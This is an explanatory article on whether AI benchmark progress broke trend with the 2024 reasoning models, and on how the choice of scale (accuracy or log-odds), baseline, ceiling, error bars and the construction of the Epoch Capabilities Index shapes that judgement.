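# Judging whether AI benchmark trends broke in 2024–2025: how the choice of scale, baseline and axis decides the answer

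## What counts as a break in a benchmark trend

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence largely through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. People plot the scores of successive models against their release dates and extend the resulting trend into the future. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first widely available reasoning model, a language model that writes out long working before it answers, and scores in mathematics, coding and science began to rise quickly. Analysts still disagree about whether that rise broke the earlier trend or continued it. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people mean different things by "break" and use different baselines.

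### Scores, the frontier and saturation

Most new models are not the best available, because developers also release small, cheap ones. Analysts who want to know the best that AI can do therefore track the frontier, which is the highest score any model has reached by a given date. The frontier can stay flat but never fall. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI, labels frontier models "SOTA on release" (state of the art), meaning that each scored strictly higher than every earlier release.

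The frontier combines results from all developers, so it can turn upward when one company speeds up and overtakes the others, even if the others continue at the same pace. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made this point about the reasoning models in a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024.

Gains on a benchmark also shrink as scores approach the highest the test allows. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, is a typical case. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, random guessing earns 25%, while GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score can't be much above 93%. The gain was 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and only 3.8 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, but this drop reflects the test's ceiling rather than a slowdown in AI.

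In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the top models were statistically indistinguishable and scored close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnation when the top models bunch together well below that ceiling. Scores on a stagnated benchmark can start rising again when a new kind of model arrives, and on a chart this looks very much like a break.

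Such revivals were common long before 2024. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, sorted 1,079 frontier curves from computer vision and language processing by shape. Of these, 460 best fit steady growth, 378 an early plateau, and 241, more than a fifth, a flat stretch followed by a sharp rise. A sharp rise on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that AI as a whole changed pace.

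### What reasoning models changed

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this is where models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Developers make reasoning models by using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach them to work through a problem at length before answering.

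OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 on September 12, 2024, along with o1-preview, an early version available immediately. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each question. It compared the new models with GPT-4o, its general-purpose model from May 2024. The percentages below are for a single attempt per question.

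| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (US mathematics olympiad qualifier) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

Judging by one comparison, better pretraining explains little of the later gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a successor of o1. After pretraining, the two models predicted unseen text about equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on a capability index, a single number estimated from many benchmarks. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

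The label "reasoning model" is imprecise. Epoch AI notes that several related changes came within the same few months: more computation per answer, heavier reinforcement learning, and written-out reasoning. Dating a break to September 2024 doesn't by itself show which of these changes caused it.

### Level shift, slope change or a curve all along

"The trend broke" can mean that scores jumped once, or that they now rise permanently faster. People also say it when growth had been accelerating all along and only later became obvious. To illustrate the differences, we can imagine an index that rises by 2 points every half-year for the first two years and then could continue in several ways.

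| Date | Old line | Level shift | Slope change | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, January | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1, July | 102 | 102 | 102 | 101.5 |
| Year 2, January | 104 | 104 | 104 | 103.5 |
| Year 2, July | 106 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Year 3, January | 108 | 114 | 110 | 109 |
| Year 3, July | 110 | 116 | 114 | 112.5 |
| Year 4, January | 112 | 118 | 118 | 116.5 |
| Year 4, July | 114 | 120 | 122 | 121 |

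In a level shift, the index gains 6 extra points at once and then continues at its old pace, so it stays 6 points above the old trend line. In a slope change, the pace doubles from 2 points per half-year to 4 without a sudden jump, and the gap keeps growing. In the smooth curve, each half-year's gain is half a point larger than the one before, so no date stands out.

Real scores carry errors of a few points, while the smooth curve never differs from the slope-change series by more than 1.5 points in these four years. Someone who saw only the noisy data could therefore defend drawing either two straight lines that meet at a corner or one gentle curve. But the forecasts soon diverge. By January of year 6, the old line would be at 120, the level-shift series at 126, the slope-change series at 134 and the smooth curve at 137.5.

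A trend can also jump and change slope at once. Epoch AI allowed for this in one fit, which used two independent straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models. It compared this fit with others, including several smooth curves.

### Months ahead of trend

Points on an index mean little to most readers, so analysts often convert them into time. A model is some number of months ahead of trend if the earlier trend line would have reached its score that much later. For a straight line the sum is short:

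months ahead = 12 × (model's score − line's value on the release date) ÷ (line's rise per year)

Epoch AI scales its public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. In the September 2026 data, o1-preview scores 135.8. The line that Epoch AI fitted to frontier models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises about 6.4 points a year and was at 132.6 on the day o1-preview came out. The model was therefore 3.2 points above the line, or about 6 months ahead of trend.

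That answer is less certain than it looks, because the 90% interval for o1-preview's score runs from 132.2 to 139.3. If the trend line is held fixed, the model would be just behind the line at the low end of that interval and a year ahead of it at the high end.

Changing the trend line affects the result more. Epoch AI's line includes models released after o1-preview, so nobody could have drawn it when o1-preview came out in September 2024. A line through two models that existed then, GPT-4 (126.2) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0, June 2024), rises 3 points a year and reaches 130.7 on o1-preview's release date. Measured against this line, o1-preview's unchanged score of 135.8 is about 20 months ahead of trend.

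One number for one model isn't enough to distinguish a level shift from a slope change, even with the right trend line. In January of year 4 in the made-up index, the series with a level shift and the series with a slope change both stand at 118, while the old line is at 112, and both are 18 months ahead of that line. Telling them apart requires results from later models.

Analysts still measure breaks in months ahead of trend, which is useful if they also give the interval. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, about 7 months ahead of trend on an index of hacking skill, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That trend line began in early 2025.

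### Discontinuities in years of past progress

Before reasoning models existed, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, was already measuring sudden advances in years of progress, for technologies from ships to explosives. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* takes the progress since the last data point before the advance, divides it by the previous yearly rate, and subtracts the years that actually passed. If that last data point was 600 units five years ago, and the technology had been gaining 2 units a year, a development that takes it to 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, which is a 95-year discontinuity.

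A discontinuity has to be at least ten years ahead of trend to be reported and a hundred years ahead to count as large. o1-preview falls far short, at half a year ahead of the steeper of the two lines above and 1.7 years ahead of the flatter one. Even on the flatter line, a ten-year discontinuity would have needed a score some 30 points above trend, whereas the whole distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is 20 points. The threshold suits a record covering centuries of shipbuilding, but it rules out almost anything on an index whose frontier starts in 2023, so a change that everyone in the field noticed could still fail to count as a discontinuity.

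When growth seems to have become lastingly faster, AI Impacts generally starts a new trend at the third point and judges later advances against the new pace. A change in slope therefore tends to register as one or two discontinuities and then become part of the baseline, so the group recorded changes in rate separately. Land speed records, for example, contain no discontinuity of more than ten years when measured against one straight line through all the records, but the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars.

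Whether a data point counts as a discontinuity, and how large it is, also depends on the trend line chosen. Splitting the land speed records into several straight trends gives four discontinuities, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a starker example, the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s far larger than any ship before it. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. Measured against a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than any exponential, it was 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size.

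AI Impacts marked a discontinuity as "robust" when a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the departure to be plain. This safeguard is sensible but subjective, and it matters for AI because the earlier record is often very short. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, did not count as a discontinuity of more than ten years, but the group had only two previous years of competition results to compare it with.

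### Why people argue about it

AI Impacts collected these cases to learn whether AI might reach human-level ability in a sudden jump or step by step. Gradual progress lets people see dangerous abilities approaching and prepare for them, while a jump requires them to finish preparing before the chart shows any sign of it.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, concluded that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat faster than before but included no very large jumps, while nostalgebraist saw a clear trend break in 2024. Recent scores lend support to both views, which do not conflict. Greenblatt was asking about a jump during 2025 and looking mainly at the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR defines as the length, in human working time, of the software tasks a model completes half the time. The break nostalgebraist describes is a change in the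 slope of the ECI in 2024.

Forecasts depend on the same distinctions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra recalls predicting the best time horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median guess to 24 because progress might recently have sped up. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about 5 hours.

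### The choices in the order they arise

An analyst who wants to say whether a trend broke has to settle five matters, most of them before drawing any line.

1. The vertical scale. From GPT-4o to o1, accuracy rose by 65 points on AIME and by 34.5 on MATH, so AIME saw the bigger leap. Count wrong answers instead and the order flips: errors fell more than sevenfold on MATH, and about three and a half times on AIME. Log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, is another option.
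2. A single benchmark or an index of many. The same pair of models differ by less than 3 points on MMLU, where little room was left. An index can draw on benchmarks of different difficulty, at the price of assumptions about how to combine them.
3. The baseline, meaning the earlier models and dates that set the old trend. This is what turned 6 months into 20 for o1-preview.
4. The horizontal axis. Most charts show release dates, but a reasoning model can buy accuracy with computation. On AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program re-ranked 1,000. All three results belong to the same model and would sit at the same date.
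5. The test. Somebody has to decide which shapes may compete, and what would count as one of them winning. A line with a corner in it will always fit past scores at least as well as a line without one, so a close fit to the past cannot settle the question alone.

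## Raw accuracy or log-odds on the vertical axis

Between GPT-4o and o1, accuracy rose more on AIME, but errors fell by a larger proportion on MATH. Log-odds reflect both changes, because the odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The odds rose about 28-fold on AIME and 12-fold on MATH, which are gains of 3.3 and 2.5 in log-odds. The AIME gain is therefore about a third larger than the MATH gain in log-odds, compared with nearly twice as large in raw accuracy.

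On most tests, accuracy would follow a curve even if ability rose at a steady pace. Log-odds can straighten that curve, which is a good reason to use them.

### Why accuracy follows an S-curve

Suppose each question has a difficulty, each model has an ability on the same scale, and a model answers correctly whenever its ability exceeds the difficulty. Accuracy is then the share of questions whose difficulty is below the model's ability. Most tests contain a few very easy questions, a few very hard ones and many in between. If ability rises steadily, accuracy therefore rises slowly through the few easy questions, quickly through the many in the middle, and slowly again through the few hard ones.

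If the difficulties of 100 questions follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, 23 of the questions lie between 0 and 1 on the difficulty scale, and 7 lie between 2 and 3. A model whose ability rises by one unit therefore gains 23 points of accuracy if it starts at 0, but only 7 if it starts at 2.

A real model's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get harder, rather than dropping from certain to zero at a threshold, but this only smooths the curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same shape from a simpler assumption: accuracy is zero while the test is too hard, then rises in a straight line with capability until the test becomes too easy. Rounding off the two corners gives an S-curve, which the paper uses to build an index of many benchmarks.

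For the logistic distribution, the S-curve and the function that undoes it are both short:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

x = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction and x is the log-odds, or logit. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and scores of 73%, 88% and 95% have log-odds of about 1, 2 and 3. Scores of 27% and 12% have log-odds of about −1 and −2. If the difficulties are spread this way, a steady rise in ability becomes a straight line in log-odds.

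### Steady progress that looks like a boom and a stall

If a series of models starts at 12% accuracy and its ability rises by exactly one logit every half-year, the scores are 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. The gains in accuracy are 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. A reader would conclude from the first three scores that progress had sped up, and from the last three that it was slowing down, although the gain in log-odds was the same at every step.

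Extending a straight line through accuracy scores makes the problem worse. The line through 27, 50 and 73% gains 23 points per half-year, so it reaches 96% after another half-year and 119% after a full year. Any rising straight line eventually passes 100%. If an analyst uses one as the old trend, later models will fall below it and seem to show a slowdown, only because they have few questions left to get right.

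Log-odds have no such limit, but they assume that difficulties follow a logistic distribution. If difficulties follow a normal distribution instead, the matching transform is the probit. On that scale, the successive steps from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% are 0.62, 0.56 and 0.49, so steady progress in log-odds becomes a mild slowdown in probits.

A test whose questions are unevenly spread in difficulty can mislead on any of these scales. Suppose half the questions are school exercises with difficulty centred on −3 and half are olympiad problems centred on 3. As ability climbs from −4 to 4 in equal steps of two, accuracy goes from 13% to 37%, 50%, 63% and 87%, and the log-odds rise by 1.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.3. Progress seems to slow and then speed up on both charts because, in the middle of the range, models can already answer most of the easy questions but few of the hard ones.

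A study of real benchmark scores gives modest support for log-odds. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid half of each model's scores and tried to predict them from the rest. They combined seven transforms, including raw scores, with twelve prediction methods. The best versions using logits (log-odds) and probits had a median error of 4.6 points, but a version that kept only the ranking of the models on each benchmark did almost as well, with a median error of 4.7. The study tested predictions of missing scores and did not examine trends over time.

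### Guessing floors and ceilings

The plain logit assumes that scores can range from 0 to 100%. On a four-option test, random guessing scores about 25%. A model that can solve a fraction q of the questions scores 0.25 + 0.75q, because it also guesses correctly on a quarter of the others. Flawed questions lower the top of the range, so if a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 90%.

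The next table applies each of these to the same steady series. The log-odds columns show the change from the previous half-year, calculated from unrounded scores without correction.

| True log-odds | Score, no floor or ceiling | Score with 25% floor | Step in log-odds | Score with 90% ceiling | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12 | 34 | – | 11 | – |
| −1 | 27 | 45 | 0.47 | 24 | 0.98 |
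| 0 | 50 | 62 | 0.70 | 45 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 73 | 80 | 0.86 | 66 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 88 | 91 | 0.95 | 79 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 95 | 96 | 0.98 | 86 | 0.45 |

Every true step is 1. With the guessing floor, the uncorrected steps double from 0.47 to 0.98, so the chart shows an acceleration that comes entirely from the transform. With the ceiling, they shrink from 0.98 to 0.45, and the chart shows an equally false slowdown. The correction measures the score from the floor and towards the ceiling:

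corrected log-odds = ln((p − floor) ÷ (ceiling − p))

This brings every step in the table back to 1. The floor is usually easy to find, since it follows from the number of options, but the ceiling is much harder to find.

One method is to audit the questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious questions, and 81% of those flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. It also found that new benchmarks often copy errors from older ones. But an audit doesn't give a hard limit on accuracy. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that flawed questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in three other benchmarks outnumber the errors that leading models make, so those models must be getting credit for some flawed questions. They may guess what the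 question writer meant, or they may have seen the answer key in training.

Another way to estimate the ceiling is to measure how often experts agree. A post hosted by NYU proposed this for GPQA, the larger set from which the GPQA Diamond questions come, where experts agreed on 74% of the questions. Leading models now score above 95% on Diamond. A 74% ceiling would therefore have been badly wrong for Diamond, though this subset may well have a higher ceiling than the full set.

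Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, which works for their purpose of detecting when the top models' scores have bunched together. This stand-in can't be used in the corrected formula, because the leading model's score would equal the ceiling and its log-odds would be infinite.

Setting the ceiling too low is as misleading as ignoring it. On a four-option test, a rise from 80% to 90% is a gain of 0.86 in corrected log-odds if the ceiling is 100%, but 1.96 if the analyst sets it at 92%. A steady trend would then seem to accelerate sharply just before the benchmark saturates. It is safer to try several plausible ceilings and check whether the bend remains.

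### Error bars on the two scales

A benchmark is a sample of questions, so a model of fixed ability would score somewhat differently on another sample of the same kind. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For accuracy p on n independent questions, it is √(p(1−p)/n). A small change in accuracy changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much, so the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(np(1−p)).

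| Questions | Score | Standard error of accuracy (points) | Standard error of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 50% | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| 198 | 90% | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 50% | 9.1 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 90% | 5.5 | 0.61 |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and the two AIME papers set each year have 30 in total, so scores on both carry sampling error. As a score rises from 50% to 90%, its error bar shrinks in accuracy but grows in log-odds, because the log-odds transform stretches the top of the scale, including the noise there.

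In the steady series, the last step is from 88% to 95%, a gain of one logit. If the two results are independent, the standard error of that gain is about 0.4 logits on a 198-question test and slightly more than 1 on a 30-question test. The 30-question test therefore can't reliably distinguish half a year of normal progress from no progress, or from twice the normal amount.

Correcting for guessing makes low scores noisier. A score of 30% on a four-option test with 198 questions has a standard error of 0.16 in plain log-odds and 0.70 in corrected log-odds, because the score is only 5 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Early models often score in this range on multiple-choice tests, so a baseline that relies on them will be unreliable.

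The usual 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the score, is unreliable on short tests. For a model that gets 27 of 30 questions right, it runs from 79 to 101%, and for a model that gets every question right, it has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks and found that even with 100 questions, these intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0 and 100%. For 27 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 74 to 97%. Calculating the usual interval in log-odds and converting it back to accuracy gives almost the same answer, 73 to 97%.

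Perfect scores are also a problem for log-odds, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. Zeng and Papailiopoulos follow the common practice of lowering such scores slightly, but the result depends on the size of the adjustment. A perfect score has log-odds of 4.6 if it is lowered to 99%, and 6.9 if it is lowered to 99.9%. In the steady series, that difference is equivalent to more than a year of progress.

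All these formulas treat the questions as independent. When several questions share a passage of text, a model that misinterprets the passage may get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such clusters could more than triple the standard error on two popular benchmarks.

Differences in how people run a test can matter more than any of this. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times, got an average of 55% with an error of 3 points, and attributed the gap to evaluation settings. After correction for guessing, the gap is about half a logit. Drawing a trend through scores from several sources can therefore create or hide a small break.

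### S-curves fitted to real frontier scores

An analyst can also fit an S-curve directly to the untransformed scores and estimate the ceiling from the data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) does this for frontier scores on five benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. It compares a straight line with two four-parameter S-curves: the logistic, which is steepest halfway up, and the Gompertz, which is steepest earlier and levels off more gradually.

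Krakauer chose between them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, with lower scores indicating better models.

| Benchmark | Frontier points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, straight line | Ceiling of the preferred S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | – |
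| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | – |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

The evidence for an S-curve is clearest on GPQA Diamond. Taken at face value, an AIC gap of 12.9 means the logistic is about 630 times more likely than the straight line to be the better description. But the logistic and Gompertz curves are tied, so the data can't show how scores will approach the ceiling. On MATH, the straight line is clearly the better description, although it can't continue past 100%. On HumanEval, the best curve levels off at an impossible 104%.

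Eight points are also very few for a curve with four adjustable numbers. The standard AIC penalises complicated curves too little in small samples. The corrected version, AICc, adds 2k(k+1)/(n−k−1) to the AIC, where k is the number of estimated quantities and n is the number of points. Here k is 5 for the logistic and 3 for the line, counting the size of the random scatter as an estimate, as is normal. The correction therefore adds 30 to the logistic's score and 6 to the line's. The totals are 46.7 for the logistic and 35.6 for the line, so the line now has the better (lower) score.

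That reversal doesn't prove the trend is a straight line either. The correction is exact only for simpler kinds of model, and if the scatter isn't counted as a parameter, the logistic keeps a lead of 2. Both versions also assume that the points vary independently around the curve, but each point on a frontier has to be higher than the last. Krakauer warns that the small sample makes rigorous conclusions provisional.

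New scores soon tested the fitted ceiling better than any criterion could. Krakauer's paper, dated April 2026, puts the ceiling of GPQA Diamond at 92%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released that February, at 95.45%, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. With a 92% ceiling, the corrected log-odds can't be calculated for either score, because that would require the logarithm of a negative number.

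### Forecasting before the steep part

Estimating a ceiling is hardest when scores are still low. The bottom of a logistic curve is almost exactly exponential, so curves with very different ceilings look nearly the same there. Suppose three models released half a year apart score 0.7, 1.8 and 4.7%. A curve that levels off at 100% passes through all three scores. A curve that levels off at 30% can pass through 0.7, 1.7 and 4.3%, which is within one question of each score on a 198-question test. Two and a half years after the third model, the first curve is at 88% and the second is at 29%.

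Ho and colleagues credit Owen (2024) with pointing out that performance is especially hard to predict before the steep part of the S-curve. They think their own method overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks, which had few high scores. An analyst who believes such an estimate will expect slow progress, and may mistake the ordinary steep part of the curve for a break.

S-curves can also mislead on measures that have no maximum. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted one to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models. The curve was steepest in June 2025, after which growth would slow. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which implies exponential growth.

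The average squared error of the S-curve was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But that comparison measures errors in the horizon itself, so it depends mostly on the few models with the longest horizons. METR had minimised errors in its logarithm, which gives a miss by a factor of two the same weight for weak and strong models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say their aim was to show how fragile such forecasts are. The later jump to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 is hard to reconcile with their curve, in which growth had been slowing since June 2025.

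### When each scale is defensible

Raw accuracy is the right scale for measuring how much of a fixed set of work a model can do. If a company wants to know what share of its support requests a model can resolve, a rise from 40% to 50% matters as much as a rise from 85% to 95%.

Raw accuracy is acceptable for judging whether improvement in ability sped up if every score compared lies between about 30 and 70% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. On a four-option test without flawed questions, that range is about 48 to 78%. Within it, the log-odds change per percentage point varies by less than a fifth, so switching scales will rarely change whether the trend appears to bend.

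Log-odds are the better choice if the scores cover a wider range, with the floor subtracted and the ceiling taken from an audit of the questions instead of a fitted curve. They are usable only while a model has enough right answers beyond those expected from guessing and enough wrong answers on sound questions. Ten of each is a reasonable minimum, because even ten wrong answers near the top of the scale give a standard error of about a third of a logit. A 30-question test meets that minimum only for scores between 33% and 67%, where raw accuracy works just as well. A 198-question test meets it for scores up to about 95%, or about 91% if eight questions are flawed and models can't get credit for them.

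A bend that appears with one plausible ceiling and disappears with another is not evidence of a break. A better transform also cannot distinguish between models if the earlier ones were all guessing or the later ones all score near the maximum. Comparing those models requires results from easier tests for the earlier ones or harder tests for the later ones.

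## Combining many benchmarks into one index

A single test can't measure AI progress for long. GPT-2 is far more capable than its predecessor GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both score close to the maximum on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of everyday reasoning. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. A benchmark hard enough to separate the models of 2025 therefore reveals little about those of 2023, but detecting a break in 2024 requires measuring both.

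A capability index solves this by placing easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. The ECI's method comes from the Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues.

### What the formula contains

The whole method rests on one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the S-curve from the previous section, C is the capability of an AI model, and D is the difficulty of a benchmark on the same scale. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. GPT-5 mini, for example, has an ECI of 142. It scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME contest, and 19% on FrontierMath. Apart from noise, these scores place the difficulty of OTIS Mock AIME below 142 and the difficulty of FrontierMath above it.

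The slope α describes how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
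| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 index points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better, but over a much narrower range.

### Fitting the formula to real scores

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models provide little information about how the benchmarks compare.

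The method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to make the sum of the squared errors in the predicted scores as small as possible, with a small penalty on extreme values. It does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not assume any trend over time.

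The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged too. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, which leaves 253 numbers to estimate. Anchoring the scale to other benchmarks instead changed the results very little. Shifting or stretching the whole scale can't bend a straight trend, because it changes every gap in the same proportion.

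On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year from 2023, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

In this made-up example, an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, but a third model has taken both tests.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
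|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – |
| Bridge | 88% | 27% |
| New | – | 73% |

Suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Old scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability is also 0. Bridge scored 88%, which corresponds to log-odds of about 2, so its capability is 2. On the hard test, Bridge scored 27%, which corresponds to log-odds of about −1, so that test's difficulty is 3. New scored 73% on the hard test, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1, so its capability is 4. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 98% for New on the easy test and 5% for Old on the hard one.

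The answer depends heavily on Bridge's score on the easy test. If a tenth of that test's answer key is wrong, the ceiling is 90% and Bridge's 88% is nearly perfect. Correcting for the ceiling increases Bridge's lead over Old from 2 units to 3.6, and New's lead over Old from 4 units to 5.6.

The slopes are also unknown in practice, and estimating them takes at least one more model with scores on both tests. Suppose a second bridge model gets 73% on the easy test, which puts it one unit below the first. If it gets 12% on the hard test, it is one logit behind there too, so the hard test also has a slope of 1 and New's lead of 4 units stands. If it gets 5%, it is two logits behind, so the slope is 2. Each logit on the hard test is then worth only half a unit of capability, and New's lead over Old falls to 3. A seven-percentage-point difference in one low score therefore changes the lead by a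 quarter. Real indexes have many bridge models, which average out such errors where the benchmarks overlap well.

### From the Rosetta scale to the ECI

The ECI applies the same formula to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a first version with nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have fixed values 20 points apart. Those models are 0.84 units apart in the Rosetta paper, so one Rosetta unit is about 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year.

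The ECI scale has no maximum, and a single value means nothing by itself. Only the gaps between models and the ratios between rates of progress are informative. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so an old model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. An analyst should therefore take all the values in a trend from the same data release.

Old, saturated benchmarks remain in the index because they connect early models to later ones. Many of their scores come from the models' developers, who may choose flattering results to report. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

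### The Bayesian revision of 2026

In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for every quantity instead of one best value. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry and Álvarez (2026) write that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

The error bars in the Rosetta paper showed how far one model's capability could move before the total error rose by 5%, a threshold that doesn't correspond to any particular probability. The Bayesian method generates thousands of draws, each a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, in proportion to how plausible they are given the scores. A model's published ECI is now its average over these draws, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of them.

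The draws also preserve errors that models share. If two models have high values because of the same new benchmark, and its difficulty is uncertain, their values rise and fall together from draw to draw. Their intervals may overlap widely even though one model is ahead in nearly every draw.

The new method also weights the scores differently. Least squares treats a 5-point error the same way at any score. The Bayesian version estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark and assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically scatter by 10 points around an expected 50%, they scatter by 4.4 points around an expected 95%. By a rough calculation, a score of 95% provided about 4% as much information about a model's capability as a score of 50% under least squares, and provides 20 to 30% as much under the Bayesian version.

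Nearly saturated results therefore matter more than before, and so does the handling of perfect scores. The new method can't use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI lowers it to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the choice of cut-off affects the results. Strong recent models are the most likely to get perfect scores, so this choice could bend the recent end of a trend. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation, so no model's capability estimate is based on extreme scores alone.

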